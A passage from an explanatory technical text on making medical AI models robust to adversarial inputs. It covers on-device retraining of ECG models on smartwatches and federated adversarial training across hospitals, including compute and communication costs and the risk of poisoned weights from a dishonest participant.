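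This is a best case, because the accelerator's speed and power figures are for running a network, and training normally needs more precise arithmetic. On the general-purpose microcontroller, the eight-layer network would need about 7 million multiplications per run if its filters were three readings wide. At one multiplication per clock cycle and 110 million cycles a second, the same training would take about four hours. A device could do that overnight on a charger, so memory is a bigger obstacle than energy for a network this small.

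Labels may be harder to get than either. Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026), in *From Biosignals to Bedside*, explain that labels for wearable data come from a second device, a clinician or the patient, and that each can introduce delays, errors and gaps. In one study they describe, participants had to wear an ECG patch for 14 days to check a watch's detection of atrial fibrillation. A watch could use its model's own answers as labels, but this would reinforce the model's mistakes.

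The second term of the TRADES loss is a partial workaround, because it compares the model's outputs on clean and altered inputs and needs no label. A watch could use it on unlabelled heartbeats to preserve robustness while it learns from the few labelled ones. The watch could also freeze every layer except the last, which would keep the robust features in the earlier layers and remove the need to store most of the layers' outputs, but would limit how far the model can adapt. A paired phone has far more memory and could do the training without sending recordings to the cloud. With any of these methods, the manufacturer should attack a sample of updated models before release, because a test of the original network is weak evidence of how robust the updated versions are.

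### Training across hospitals without pooling data

Hospitals can also improve a shared model without giving each other their patients' scans. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them:

θ = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + nₘθₘ) / n

Here θ₁ to θₘ are the weights from the m hospitals, n₁ to nₘ are the numbers of scans they used, and n is the total number of scans. The server sends the average back, and the next round begins. To make the training adversarial, each hospital runs PGD on its own scans against its current copy of the model. Yenumala and colleagues present federated learning as a setting for their defences but did not train a model this way.

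The hospitals do the extra computation, and ten-step PGD requires 11 times as many passes as ordinary training. If the server waits for every hospital, each round lasts as long as the slowest computer takes. A hospital that needs five minutes of computation per round for ordinary training would need up to 55, and hospitals that finished sooner would have to wait.

Adversarial training does not change the number of weights, so each hospital still sends the same amount of data per round. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up 45 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Over 100 rounds, each hospital would send and receive about 9 gigabytes in total. The ECG student model of Wong and colleagues would need less than 4 megabytes.

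Adversarial training could still increase communication by requiring more rounds. Each hospital attacks its own copy of the model, so the copies train on different adversarial examples as well as different patients and may drift further apart. The average of several robust networks is not necessarily robust. Averaging more often would limit the drift, but doubling the number of rounds would double the data sent. The hospitals also need to scale their images in the same way, or the same ε will allow larger changes at one site than at another.

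Sharing a model also gives every participant its weights, so anyone with access at one hospital could build a white-box attack on all the others. A dishonest participant could also send back weights designed to damage the shared model. Adversarial training does not protect against this because the attack changes the model rather than the scan, so the server needs a separate check on the weights it receives.
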